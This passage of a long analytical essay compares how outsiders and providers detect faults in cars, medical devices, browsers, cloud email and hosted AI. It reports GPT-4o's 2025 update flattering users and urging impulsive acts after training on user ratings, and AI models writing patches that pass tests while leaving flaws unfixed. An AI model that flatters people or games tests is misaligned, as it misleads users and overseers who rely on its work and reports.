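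All these rules are mainly about repairing one car. A garage with perfect access could trace a fault much better, but it would still need pooled records to connect that fault with the same fault in other towns. The carmaker has those records for the entire fleet. The shoe shop's exported sessions have the same limit.

### Servicing medical devices, and the missing count

Medical device makers have had a similar dispute with independent repairers. The makers warned that outsiders did poor work on equipment such as scanners and ventilators, and Congress ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to look into it. In 2018 the agency reported that there was insufficient evidence to conclude that a widespread public health problem existed. It found that many manufacturers and many independent firms serviced devices well, and that most complaints about bad servicing were actually about work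 that had changed what a device did. It considered independent servicers critical to the health system and did not propose new regulation of them.

The report weakens the claim that safety requires the manufacturer to do all the maintenance. It offers little evidence about detection, because the FDA examined whether independent servicers cause harm, not how many faults they find. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the agency. Independent servicers have no such duty, so a fault their technician finds may enter the record under the hospital's or manufacturer's name, or not at all.

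The car data have the same gap. Early warning reports, recall statistics, inspection results and insurance claims do not record how many safety defects an independent repairer found before the carmaker did. This is the weakest point in the analogy between cars and AI. Independent garages handle many cars and probably see a defect first sometimes, but the number of such cases could be large or close to zero. Mechanics are paid to get the car back on the road, and one who replaces a failed part without asking why it failed has not detected a safety defect.

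A researcher could use repair invoices to check whether signs of a defect appear in independent shops before they appear in the carmaker's own files. NHTSA notes that these shops already use common diagnostic and invoicing software, which can identify cars with open recalls. With access to the invoices, the researcher could look for a rise in replacements of the defective part before each past recall, then compare its date with that of the first warning in the carmaker's files. The researcher would need the carmaker's help or a court order to get the date of that warning.

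## Outside researchers and software security disclosure

Google and Mozilla track security flaws in Chrome and Firefox in public databases. Researchers have used these to compare the number of flaws outsiders found with the number the companies found themselves, a count nobody has made for cars. The software industry also has a routine called coordinated disclosure, in which an outside researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker and publishes it after a fix or a deadline.

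### From report to fix

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. On 10 August 2026 it reported five flaws in VirtualBox, an Oracle program that lets a computer run a second operating system inside the first. Oracle fixed them on 15 September, 36 days later, according to *Reporting Transparency*, the team's public log of its reports.

Google Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix each flaw it reports (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. Otherwise it publishes on day 90, or up to 14 days later if a fix is nearly ready. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, the team publishes it along with an assessment of the vendor's response. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven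 days.

The flaw usually also gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Anyone who runs the software can look up whether their version is affected, and two researchers can tell when they have found the same flaw. Many large vendors assign the numbers for their own products.

The deadline lets a researcher warn the public without the vendor's agreement. Sam Boyden, the insurance analyst who emailed NHTSA about Firestone's tyres, set no deadline, and 22 months passed before the agency opened an investigation.

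### Full disclosure or silence

In the early 1990s many vendors wanted researchers to keep quiet about a flaw until a patch was ready, however long that took. Some researchers lost patience and posted full details on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, often with code that exploited the flaw. They argued that attackers might already know about it and that vendors would hurry only if customers were watching. Vendors answered that a public post gave thousands of people the means to exploit a flaw they would never have found themselves. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy". The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, had adopted a compromise in 2000, under which it would normally publish 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the vendor had a patch.

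Much of the dispute depends on how often somebody else finds the same flaw. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, examined more than 31,000 valid reports of security flaws in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. In the versions that ordinary people use, about 9% of the flaws were independently reported by a second person. The share that attackers could also find is probably higher, because a fix ends the chance of rediscovery and attackers don't file reports.

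The other crux is how vendors behave without a deadline. Project Zero's researchers had reported flaws without deadlines for over a decade, and found that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. With deadlines, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time by July 2025.

The policy has also led the team to publish 95 flaws before users could get a patch. The team argues that this hardly helped attackers, since a single flaw is usually only one part of a working attack and anyone able to build the rest could find another flaw to use instead. This is the team's assessment of its own policy. The team acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports before those that come without a deadline, so an unknown researcher should not expect a 95.5% success rate.

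Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also announced the affected vendor and product within a week of each report. Willis (2025) explains that this gives early notice to companies that build the affected software into their own products and will have to pass on the fix. The security expert Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

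### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

Project Zero's comparison of its own past and present can't separate the effect of deadlines from the effects of other changes at software companies. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that became public before a patch existed with flaws that stayed private. It estimated that publication made an unreleased patch nearly two and a half times as likely to come out at any given moment. For a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing the patch on any given day, publication would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

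Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the study's figures for 2001 to 2003 and found what looks like the opposite result, with publicly disclosed flaws going unpatched for longer. Both results could be right. If researchers tended to keep the most dangerous flaws private, vendors would have patched those quickly anyway, and disclosure would look useless in a raw comparison. Arora and colleagues allowed for severity, but not for every reason a researcher might disclose a flaw. For example, a researcher may disclose it because the vendor is slow, which would make disclosure look less effective than it is.

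Project Zero's log gives more recent fix times, though without a comparison group. By 3 November 2026, the team had reported 107 flaws that year. Vendors had fixed 57 of them in a median of 42 days, all but three within 90 days. That median will probably rise as vendors fix the slower cases, since 44 reports were still open and within their deadline.

The other six had passed the deadline without a fix, and five of those were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. So Project Zero, which Google owns, has publicly listed Google as late. Its commitment to publish on a fixed schedule partly makes up for its lack of independent ownership. An AI provider could make the same commitment for its internal safety team.

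### How much outsiders find

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of the schemes for Chrome and Firefox. Bounty hunters reported 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Chrome's scheme paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties and Firefox's about $570,000 for 190, which compared well with the cost of hiring full-time researchers. Most recipients earned only one reward.

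Using data up to 2022, Atefi and colleagues found that outsiders submitted 48% of the valid reports for Chromium and 30% of those for Firefox. These shares are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because they include repeat reports and flaws in test versions.

Atefi and colleagues found that outside researchers reported a different mix of flaws from internal staff, which suggests that a company's own staff can't fully replace them. In Chromium, Google's staff most often reported reads or writes outside the memory set aside for some data, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory that the browser had already released. Outsiders submitted more reports of critical flaws than staff did. They also focused more on versions in public use, which accounted for 78.9% of their Chromium reports and 50.1% of the internal ones. The differences in type, severity and affected component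 were statistically significant in both browsers studied.

The different mix of flaws doesn't prove that Google would have missed what outsiders found, because once Google fixes a reported flaw, nobody can know whether its own staff would have found it later. But one would expect a different mix if outsiders work differently from staff, and that difference makes them valuable in the two-detector formula. Outsiders had blind spots too. They seldom reported flaws in Firefox's XPConnect component, although attackers exploited it more than any other. That comparison rests on only 18 exploited flaws.

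### What outsiders needed, and what they get with hosted AI

The people who found flaws in Chrome had a copy of it on their own computers, along with Chromium's source code. They could test it on broken web pages for as long as they liked, inspect its memory and compare it with earlier versions. A researcher who studies a hosted AI system has to work through an account, where each test costs money or counts towards a limit, appears in the provider's logs and may run on a slightly different system from the previous day's. Open-weight models give researchers a copy of the model itself, but not of a harness or monitoring system that runs only on the provider's servers.

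Researchers also needed legal protection. In 2005 Michael Lynn resigned from a security company to give a talk on flaws in Cisco's routers, and Cisco and his former employer went to court to stop him discussing them further. In the United States, a copyright exemption now covers much good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, and since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith research as computer crime. But the policy does not prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. A hosted system also runs on somebody else's computers, so researchers who test it depend much more on permission. In the refund example, the provider might give permission, but the shoe shop might still regard the researcher's fake return as fraud.

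A channel for reports is easier to provide. Google, for example, has a separate bounty programme for its AI products, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). A later section covers which AI flaws such programmes accept.

Providers can also offer researchers payment and credit, but credit is most valuable when other people can confirm the finding. If the provider fixes a hosted system overnight, outsiders can no longer reproduce the flaw, and the researcher has only recordings of it. Fixing the system centrally does make it safer in one respect, because customers don't need to install a patch and attackers can't study one to learn about the flaw.

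However, publishing a flaw before it is fixed may be more dangerous with AI than with ordinary software. Project Zero defends its deadline by arguing that attackers must do much more work before they can use what it publishes. But someone who reads that a printed label is enough to get a refund can try it the same day. Researchers who want to set deadlines for AI providers may therefore have to withhold the exact method or agree to shorter deadlines, since a provider can repair its own servers without waiting for users.

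### The surge of 2026

These arrangements date from a period when finding a flaw usually required a skilled person's time. On 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs published since January, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code.

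VulnCheck says attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of the flaws, but if that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Google's analysts count far fewer exploited flaws, presumably because they use a stricter definition, but they also see an increase. They found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*). They attribute the rise mainly to fast attacks on selected high-risk flaws, not to a surge in flaws unknown to vendors. Attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, which reveals what the patch fixed. Patches therefore increasingly disclose the flaws they fix, and users who wait a month to install them take a greater risk than they used to.

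### When finding outruns fixing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model, which it uses itself and makes available to partners. It reports flaws in open-source software to the software's maintainers and keeps a public ledger of these reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses the ledger as it stood on 2 November. The table combines VulnCheck's figures with the breakdown in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

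| Findings in Anthropic's ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Made public | 7,349 |
| Public: duplicates | 1,654 |
| Public: withdrawn | 419 |
| Public: not yet reported to the maintainer | 193 |
| Public: reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Public: marked as fixed | 217 |

Anthropic had marked about 4% of the public findings as fixed, not counting duplicates and withdrawn entries. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's review, calls the result "a staggering failure".

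The ledger makes the project look worse than it is. Garrity found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Vendors usually publish a CVE when they have a fix, so the ledger seems to lag behind the repairs. It also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. More than half of the open entries had appeared since 8 September, so many of them might have met a 90-day deadline.

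But about 2,300 entries were already open on 8 September. Over the next eight weeks, the number marked as fixed rose by only 15, while the number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. Garrity thinks other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending, in which case attackers could be finding them too.

Part of the delay is at Anthropic. *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws by October, but that people had been able to check only about 6,000. Anthropic now offers maintainers a scanner on request for their own projects, which leaves the checking to them. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind the data-transfer tool curl,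 received 45 reports and has published 34 of them. Of those 34, his project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had not yet assessed nine.

One project's results can't refute an average over many projects, and curl is unusually well examined, so its remaining flaws may be harder to find. Still, when a report is wrong, Stenberg's team has to investigate it, while Anthropic loses almost nothing. The shoe shop's bookkeeper would likewise have to check each alarm from a monitor that raised 40 a day.

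AI might also write the patches, but in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found that two leading models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rarely produced a complete one. The models were given six serious, complicated flaws to repair, under varied instructions. They often blocked only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause unfixed. Some patches changed how the program behaved. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but the result is a reason to have somebody else test a repair before millions of computers install it.

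A disclosure deadline works by making delay embarrassing for a vendor that has the staff to fix the flaw. It does much less for three volunteers with 200 reports, who may patch the easiest flaws first or rush fixes for the dangerous ones. As flaws become easier to find, researchers will help more by checking their reports, explaining which flaws are dangerous and supplying tested patches than by finding more flaws. Project Zero already does some of this and often suggests a patch.

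### How bounty programmes responded

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. It had asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that bounties give people too strong a reason to make up problems. The project still wanted valid reports. It moved them to GitHub, decided that this was a mistake and returned to its old reporting platform, HackerOne, on 1 March, still without paying, as curl (2026) describes.

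In October, Google suspended most of its bounty programme for open-source software until 2027 because automated reports had increased and the vast majority of them were invalid. It still accepts reports about weaknesses in the projects' supply chains. GitHub split its programme into a public one and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Private programmes are usually open only to people with a record of good reports, which saves a lot of checking. But Finifter and colleagues found that most people who earned a bounty had earned just one, so a programme that relies on past success could shut out many of the people who used to find flaws.

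Google's changes to the Chrome bounty are more encouraging. It cut payments in May, and in July Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) described using its Gemini models to find, sort and patch Chrome's flaws in-house. In October it partly reversed the cuts. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the base payment for memory corruption flaws rose fourfold to $2,000, and that high-impact flaws can now earn up to $20,000. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) notes the focus on complex memory flaws. Google may have learned which flaws its own tools find easily and decided to pay outsiders for the rest. A company using the two-detector formula to get the most from outsiders would do the same, but this also lets the company decide where they look.

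### AI providers as outside detectors

When Anthropic searches curl for flaws, it is an outsider with far more computing power than nearly any independent researcher and no obvious reason to withhold what it finds. Vertical integration into security tools can therefore improve the detection of flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's direct contribution is still modest, at about 0.5% of this year's CVEs. Most of the surge in CVEs comes from the many researchers and companies that use AI tools.

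Outside researchers may increasingly miss the same flaws, because many of their tools run on models from a few providers. The providers also decide who may use the strongest models for this work. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how Anthropic reorganised that access into three tiers in October. Anthropic has a good reason to be selective, since a model that finds flaws for maintainers can also find them for attackers. But a researcher wanting to use such a model on Anthropic's own products might need Anthropic's approval first.

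The provider also accumulates findings that it has not made public. By November, Anthropic had about 30,600 of them. Many may be false alarms or duplicates, but anyone who stole the list would have a head start in attacking a great deal of software.

An AI provider makes its own harness and monitoring tools, so it needs outsiders to look for flaws in them. Rival providers are probably the best equipped to do this, because their own models are strong enough to find the flaws and they can use them without the maker's permission. They also have a commercial motive to publish what they find, although this might tempt them to exaggerate.

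## Cloud services whose provider holds the logs

Researchers could study Chrome on their own computers, but a company that uses Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, has no copy of the software. Microsoft also keeps the records of who opened which mailbox, and the customer sees only what its licence includes. Hosted AI agents work in much the same way, so the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion is probably their closest precedent. A customer noticed that intrusion before Microsoft did, although Microsoft ran the mail service, the identity system that controls access to mailboxes, and the monitoring of both.

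The most complete account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of government officials and private security experts, spoke to 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

### A customer's alarm

In May 2023, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government began reading email accounts by using a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens. On 15 June, the US State Department's security team noticed unusual access to the department's mailboxes. The next day, an alert the team had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times.

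The alert used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to mailbox messages. The team had the log only because the department paid for a more expensive licence. The team had listed the applications that normally opened its mailboxes and how they behaved, and the alert flagged anything that departed from the pattern. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that same Friday.

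Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected a device, and took ten days to discover the forged passes. By 27 June it had revoked the key and believed the intruders were shut out, because they had started sending phishing emails to get back in.

Microsoft eventually counted 22 affected organisations, including the State Department, and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and a congressman. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft dated the first break-in to 15 May, but it relied on logs that it normally kept for 30 days, so the real date may be earlier.

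### What Microsoft had missed

Microsoft had not detected the theft of the key or its use. When the Board finished its review nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. Its staff had drawn up 46 hypotheses, but the company had not kept the logs that might have answered the question. Holding all the records helps a provider only if it collects the right ones and keeps them long enough.

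The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion by itself if it had checked for login credentials that its system had not issued. Other large cloud companies had better protection. Google, for example, records many of its login credentials in a database when it issues them, so it can recognise a forgery. This supports part of the case for integration, since one such check at Microsoft would have protected every customer, but customers had no way to know that the check was missing.

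### What customers without the log could know

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later imitated the mail theft in a test and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving traces in the MailItemsAccessed log. Any victim with that log therefore had a chance of catching them, but few if any of the other victims had paid for it.

The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on detailed logging, but it had never collected the earlier entries because the department lacked the licence. Microsoft first reported that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed that they had had access since 6 June. Microsoft also used internal logs that customers could not see. The department asked for these but received only part of what it needed, so it could not fully assess the damage.

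British victims also lacked the log, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. Microsoft had initially suggested, incorrectly, that the theft was from phones and other devices, so the centre spent two days collecting as many of them as it could.

The log alone would not have been enough for most customers. It was so large that few organisations analysed it in detail, while the State Department's team had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. Even that team missed one of the department's compromised accounts, which investigators found only when they examined a server the intruders had rented. The shoe shop can export its agent's sessions, but it would also need somebody to write an alert, perhaps one that compares each refund with the warehouse's list of arrivals.

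The State Department was independent of Microsoft in ownership, method and incentive, but less so in information, because Microsoft decided which events the log recorded and who could buy access to it. If the intruders had read mail in a way the log did not record, the alert would not have triggered.

### A correction six months late

Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on 11 July 2023. Wiz, a cloud security company, then did its own limited review and found that the stolen key could have given access to many more kinds of application than Microsoft had reported.

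On 6 September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) announced that the technical investigation was over. According to this account, a system crash in April 2021 had produced a file that accidentally contained the key. Staff had moved the file to a less protected network, where the intruders could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable explanation.

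Soon afterwards Microsoft realised it had never found a crash file containing the key. It told the Board in November but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked when it would. Microsoft had considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believe the provider has found the cause will also believe it has fixed the vulnerability. Microsoft still thinks the key most likely leaked through staff mistakes and the engineer's account.

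No customer could have corrected the story, because Microsoft held what evidence there was. Customers also couldn't easily check whether they had been victims. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), noted that Microsoft was telling them to examine logs going back to April 2021. But customers with an ordinary business licence could see logs only as far back as June 2023, and most of those with the expensive licence only as far back as September 2022.

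### Who gets the logs now

Eight days after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft agreed to provide more of its logs for free. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, Microsoft promised customers with standard auditing detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data, and extended the default storage period from 90 to 180 days. CISA's director said CISA had worked with Microsoft on the change for over a year. CIO Dive attributes the decision to public criticism from lawmakers, so the intrusion seems to have sped up a change that CISA already wanted.

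Microsoft began releasing some of the logs in September 2023. US federal agencies got the expanded logs in February 2024, whatever their licence (The Hacker News, 2024). For other customers, the log used to detect the intruders was available in preview on standard licences by 20 May 2024, according to *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit*, a post by arishojaswi (2024) on Microsoft's community blog. Administrators had to run a command for each standard mailbox to make sure its records were uploaded. According to *MC711333*, a notice to administrators, Microsoft planned to complete the full release by mid-September 2024, 14 months after the announcement. Customers who pay more still get longer storage and easier export.

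CISA published a guide to using the new logs in January 2025, which should help organisations that lack the State Department's experience.

The Board wanted the whole industry to go further. In its April 2024 report, it said that charging extra for detailed security logs "should stop". It recommended that cloud companies agree on a minimum standard, under which all access to a customer's business data, including by the cloud company itself, would produce a log that the customer could read without charge for at least six months. The Board could only make recommendations, but it also wanted FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, to require free logs from cloud companies that sell to the government.

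Six months of logs would have covered the known mail thefts of 2023 but would not have helped anyone trace a key that may have leaked in 2021. The Board thought a provider should keep logs from its systems that handle such keys while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

### Flaws fixed without a public entry

Customers also used to hear little about flaws in cloud services. Coordinated disclosure normally ends with an entry in the CVE catalogue, but the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, last updated in January 2018, excluded flaws that existed only in an online service under the vendor's full control. According to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), cloud companies generally did not disclose a flaw they had fixed unless customers had to act.

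Providers have reasons to keep such notices narrow. In *Anatomy of a cloud service security update*, Gupta (2022), who ran Microsoft's security response centre, described the company's practice of telling as few people as possible, so that affected customers had time to act before the flaw became widely known. Gupta also pointed out that a cloud provider can install fixes in real time. A security team with hundreds of patches to install may not want to read about one the provider has already installed.

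But a customer may need to know about a flaw even when there is nothing to install, because somebody could have used it before the fix and the customer would want to check its logs for that period. Customers also can't compare the safety of two cloud services if neither publishes its flaws. The Board therefore recommended CVE entries for all cloud vulnerabilities, including the one that had helped the intruders get into business mailboxes.

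Microsoft announced on 27 June 2024 that it would publish CVE entries for critical flaws in its cloud services, whether or not customers had to act. SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reported a similar promise from Google Cloud later that year. Both companies have kept publishing such entries. In July 2026 Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed a critical flaw in BigQuery and two other data products that could have let an attacker take over another customer's code repository. Google had already fixed it. In a post about Microsoft's cloud entries from May 2026, Security Point Break (2026) argues that customers should read such notices because, although the provider repairs the service, customers remain responsible for how they configured it and what data they exposed.

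These promises cover only critical flaws, and the catalogue's rules don't require much more. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbid a company to refuse an entry solely because a flaw is in a cloud service or an AI system. They recommend publishing any flaw that could cause significant harm, or that others need to act on or assess, but do not require it. The company also decides what counts as significant harm.

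If the company accepts that a flaw exists but won't give it a number, an outsider who knows about the flaw can ask another body in the programme to do so. Outsiders can find flaws in cloud services without seeing the provider's logs. Microsoft (2024) credited Wiz and another research firm with discovering several flaws in its Azure Machine Learning service, and fixed them in May 2024. But when only the company's own staff have found a flaw, nobody outside knows to ask for a number.

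Many AI defects would not qualify anyway, because the catalogue covers only security flaws. The refund fault might qualify if fraudsters could trigger it on purpose, but a fault that made a chatbot give wrong advice about medicines probably would not.

### How often the provider notices first

In the Exchange case, a customer with access to the logs found an intrusion that the provider had missed. But that customer, the State Department, is the only one of the 22 affected organisations known to have done so. Microsoft identified the other 21 and the 503 personal accounts, and the Board says that nobody else could have identified most of them. Unlike the State Department, which could search only its own mailboxes, Microsoft could search everyone's. Once it had revoked the key, it also knew that any further use of it was hostile.

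The State Department noticed the symptom and reported it. Without that report, the intruders might have kept reading mail for months. Microsoft then traced the symptom to the key, connected the cases and made the repair. On its own, the department might have gone on looking for stolen passwords, and most of the other victims might never have known about the intrusion.

Microsoft evidently also catches intrusions that customers have not noticed. It has a standard warning for customers when it sees a foreign government targeting them or breaking into their accounts, and it probably wouldn't need one if this were rare. The warnings don't always work. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's email looked fraudulent, and learned from the FBI about a month later that somebody had broken into his account. The warnings also cover failed attacks, so counting them would not show how many successful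 intrusions Microsoft caught before the customer did.

The Board's report can't provide that number because it covers a single intrusion, which a customer happened to detect. As with the famous car recalls, the cases that the provider caught without publicity are missing. A fair comparison would need a large sample of intrusions and a record of who noticed each one first, and it would still leave out those that nobody noticed.

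If Microsoft catches 95 of every 100 intrusions on its own, customers' logs can help detect at most the other five, but those might be the worst, because a provider's monitoring is probably weakest when its own identity system has failed. In 2023, Microsoft's identity system treated intruders as legitimate users, and they could have opened essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. The State Department's alert worked because it looked at how the mailboxes were being read, which did not depend on whether Microsoft had accepted the intruders' credentials.

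## Who found the AI failures of 2025 and 2026

The Cyber Safety Review Board could establish who had noticed the Exchange intrusion, and when, because Microsoft and the other organisations involved answered its questions. For AI failures, most dates come from the providers, which sometimes publish detailed accounts afterwards. Customers' logs and victims' statements allow a partial check of those dates.

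### Two failures in 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

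*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained. Before the release, some of OpenAI's own expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated evaluations looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version.

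The A/B test was badly suited to detecting this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped make the model too agreeable. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. The expert testers instead talked to the model and judged its answers against OpenAI's written principles, which let them notice a hint of the problem.

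OpenAI still responded well after the update was out. It owned both the model and the chat service, could see how people were using them, and had rolled back the update for all users about five days after the release began.

Anthropic took longer to find a set of faults that summer. In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs. InfoQ (2025) traces the bugs to the systems that run the model and route requests to it, and mentions the difficulty of serving Claude on three kinds of hardware.

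By 9 September Anthropic had acknowledged two of the bugs. One affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, as Willison (2025) noted at the time. Anthropic published its full account on 17 September, about six weeks after the first complaints.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a worse model. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, but its customers couldn't check. A user who gets a mediocre answer has no good one to compare it with, and may blame bad luck or a badly worded question.

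### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to complain in much the same way. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes, all of them in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. It reversed this on 7 April, after 34 days.
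- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing the reasons for what it was doing. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April, after 15 days.
- On 16 April, it instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, which made the code worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after four days.

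Soon after the first change, users began reporting that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March. As in 2025, it found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

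Anthropic expected from its tests that the lower reasoning setting would give slightly worse answers in return for much shorter waits, and a message in the product explained the change. Users disagreed with Anthropic about whether the trade was worth making, and Anthropic could not have learned this from internal tests.

The bug that discarded reasoning is a better test of detection. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. One reason is that the staff were not using quite the same product as the customers. An experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It has since promised that more of its staff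 will use exactly what customers use. (The next section considers whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the bug.)

Anthropic itself found the problem with the word limit. Several weeks of testing before the release had shown no harm. Anthropic then removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It located the fault within four days, but it was investigating only because users had been complaining for weeks.

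Anthropic thanked the people who had sent feedback from within the product or posted reproducible examples online. It called them "the ones who ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

The thanks came on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later that it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been open, pointing to its public list of changes and detailed account of the causes. Dave Kennedy's team at the security firm TrustedSec had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Kennedy, who runs the firm, welcomed the explanation but thought a month was too long to wait for it.

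None of the three changes affected customers who used their own harness with Anthropic's API, so an outside laboratory testing the model that way would have found nothing wrong. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and the much older Opus 4.1 in 51%. Comparing models this way is useful but can easily miss a fault in the harness. A customer with one harness from Anthropic and another from somebody else could have given both the same task and seen which had got worse.

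### One customer's logs

Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed the best-known complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page in early April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes Laurenzo as saying that her group had searched months of logs to understand why Claude had become worse at complex engineering since February. Ben Vanik did the data analysis, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026).

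Vanik also published it separately as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). It covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Claude wrote it from Vanik's session logs. Claude Code saves these logs on the user's own computer, so Vanik could go back through two months of work without asking Anthropic for anything.

The analysis found a large change in how the agent worked:

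| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
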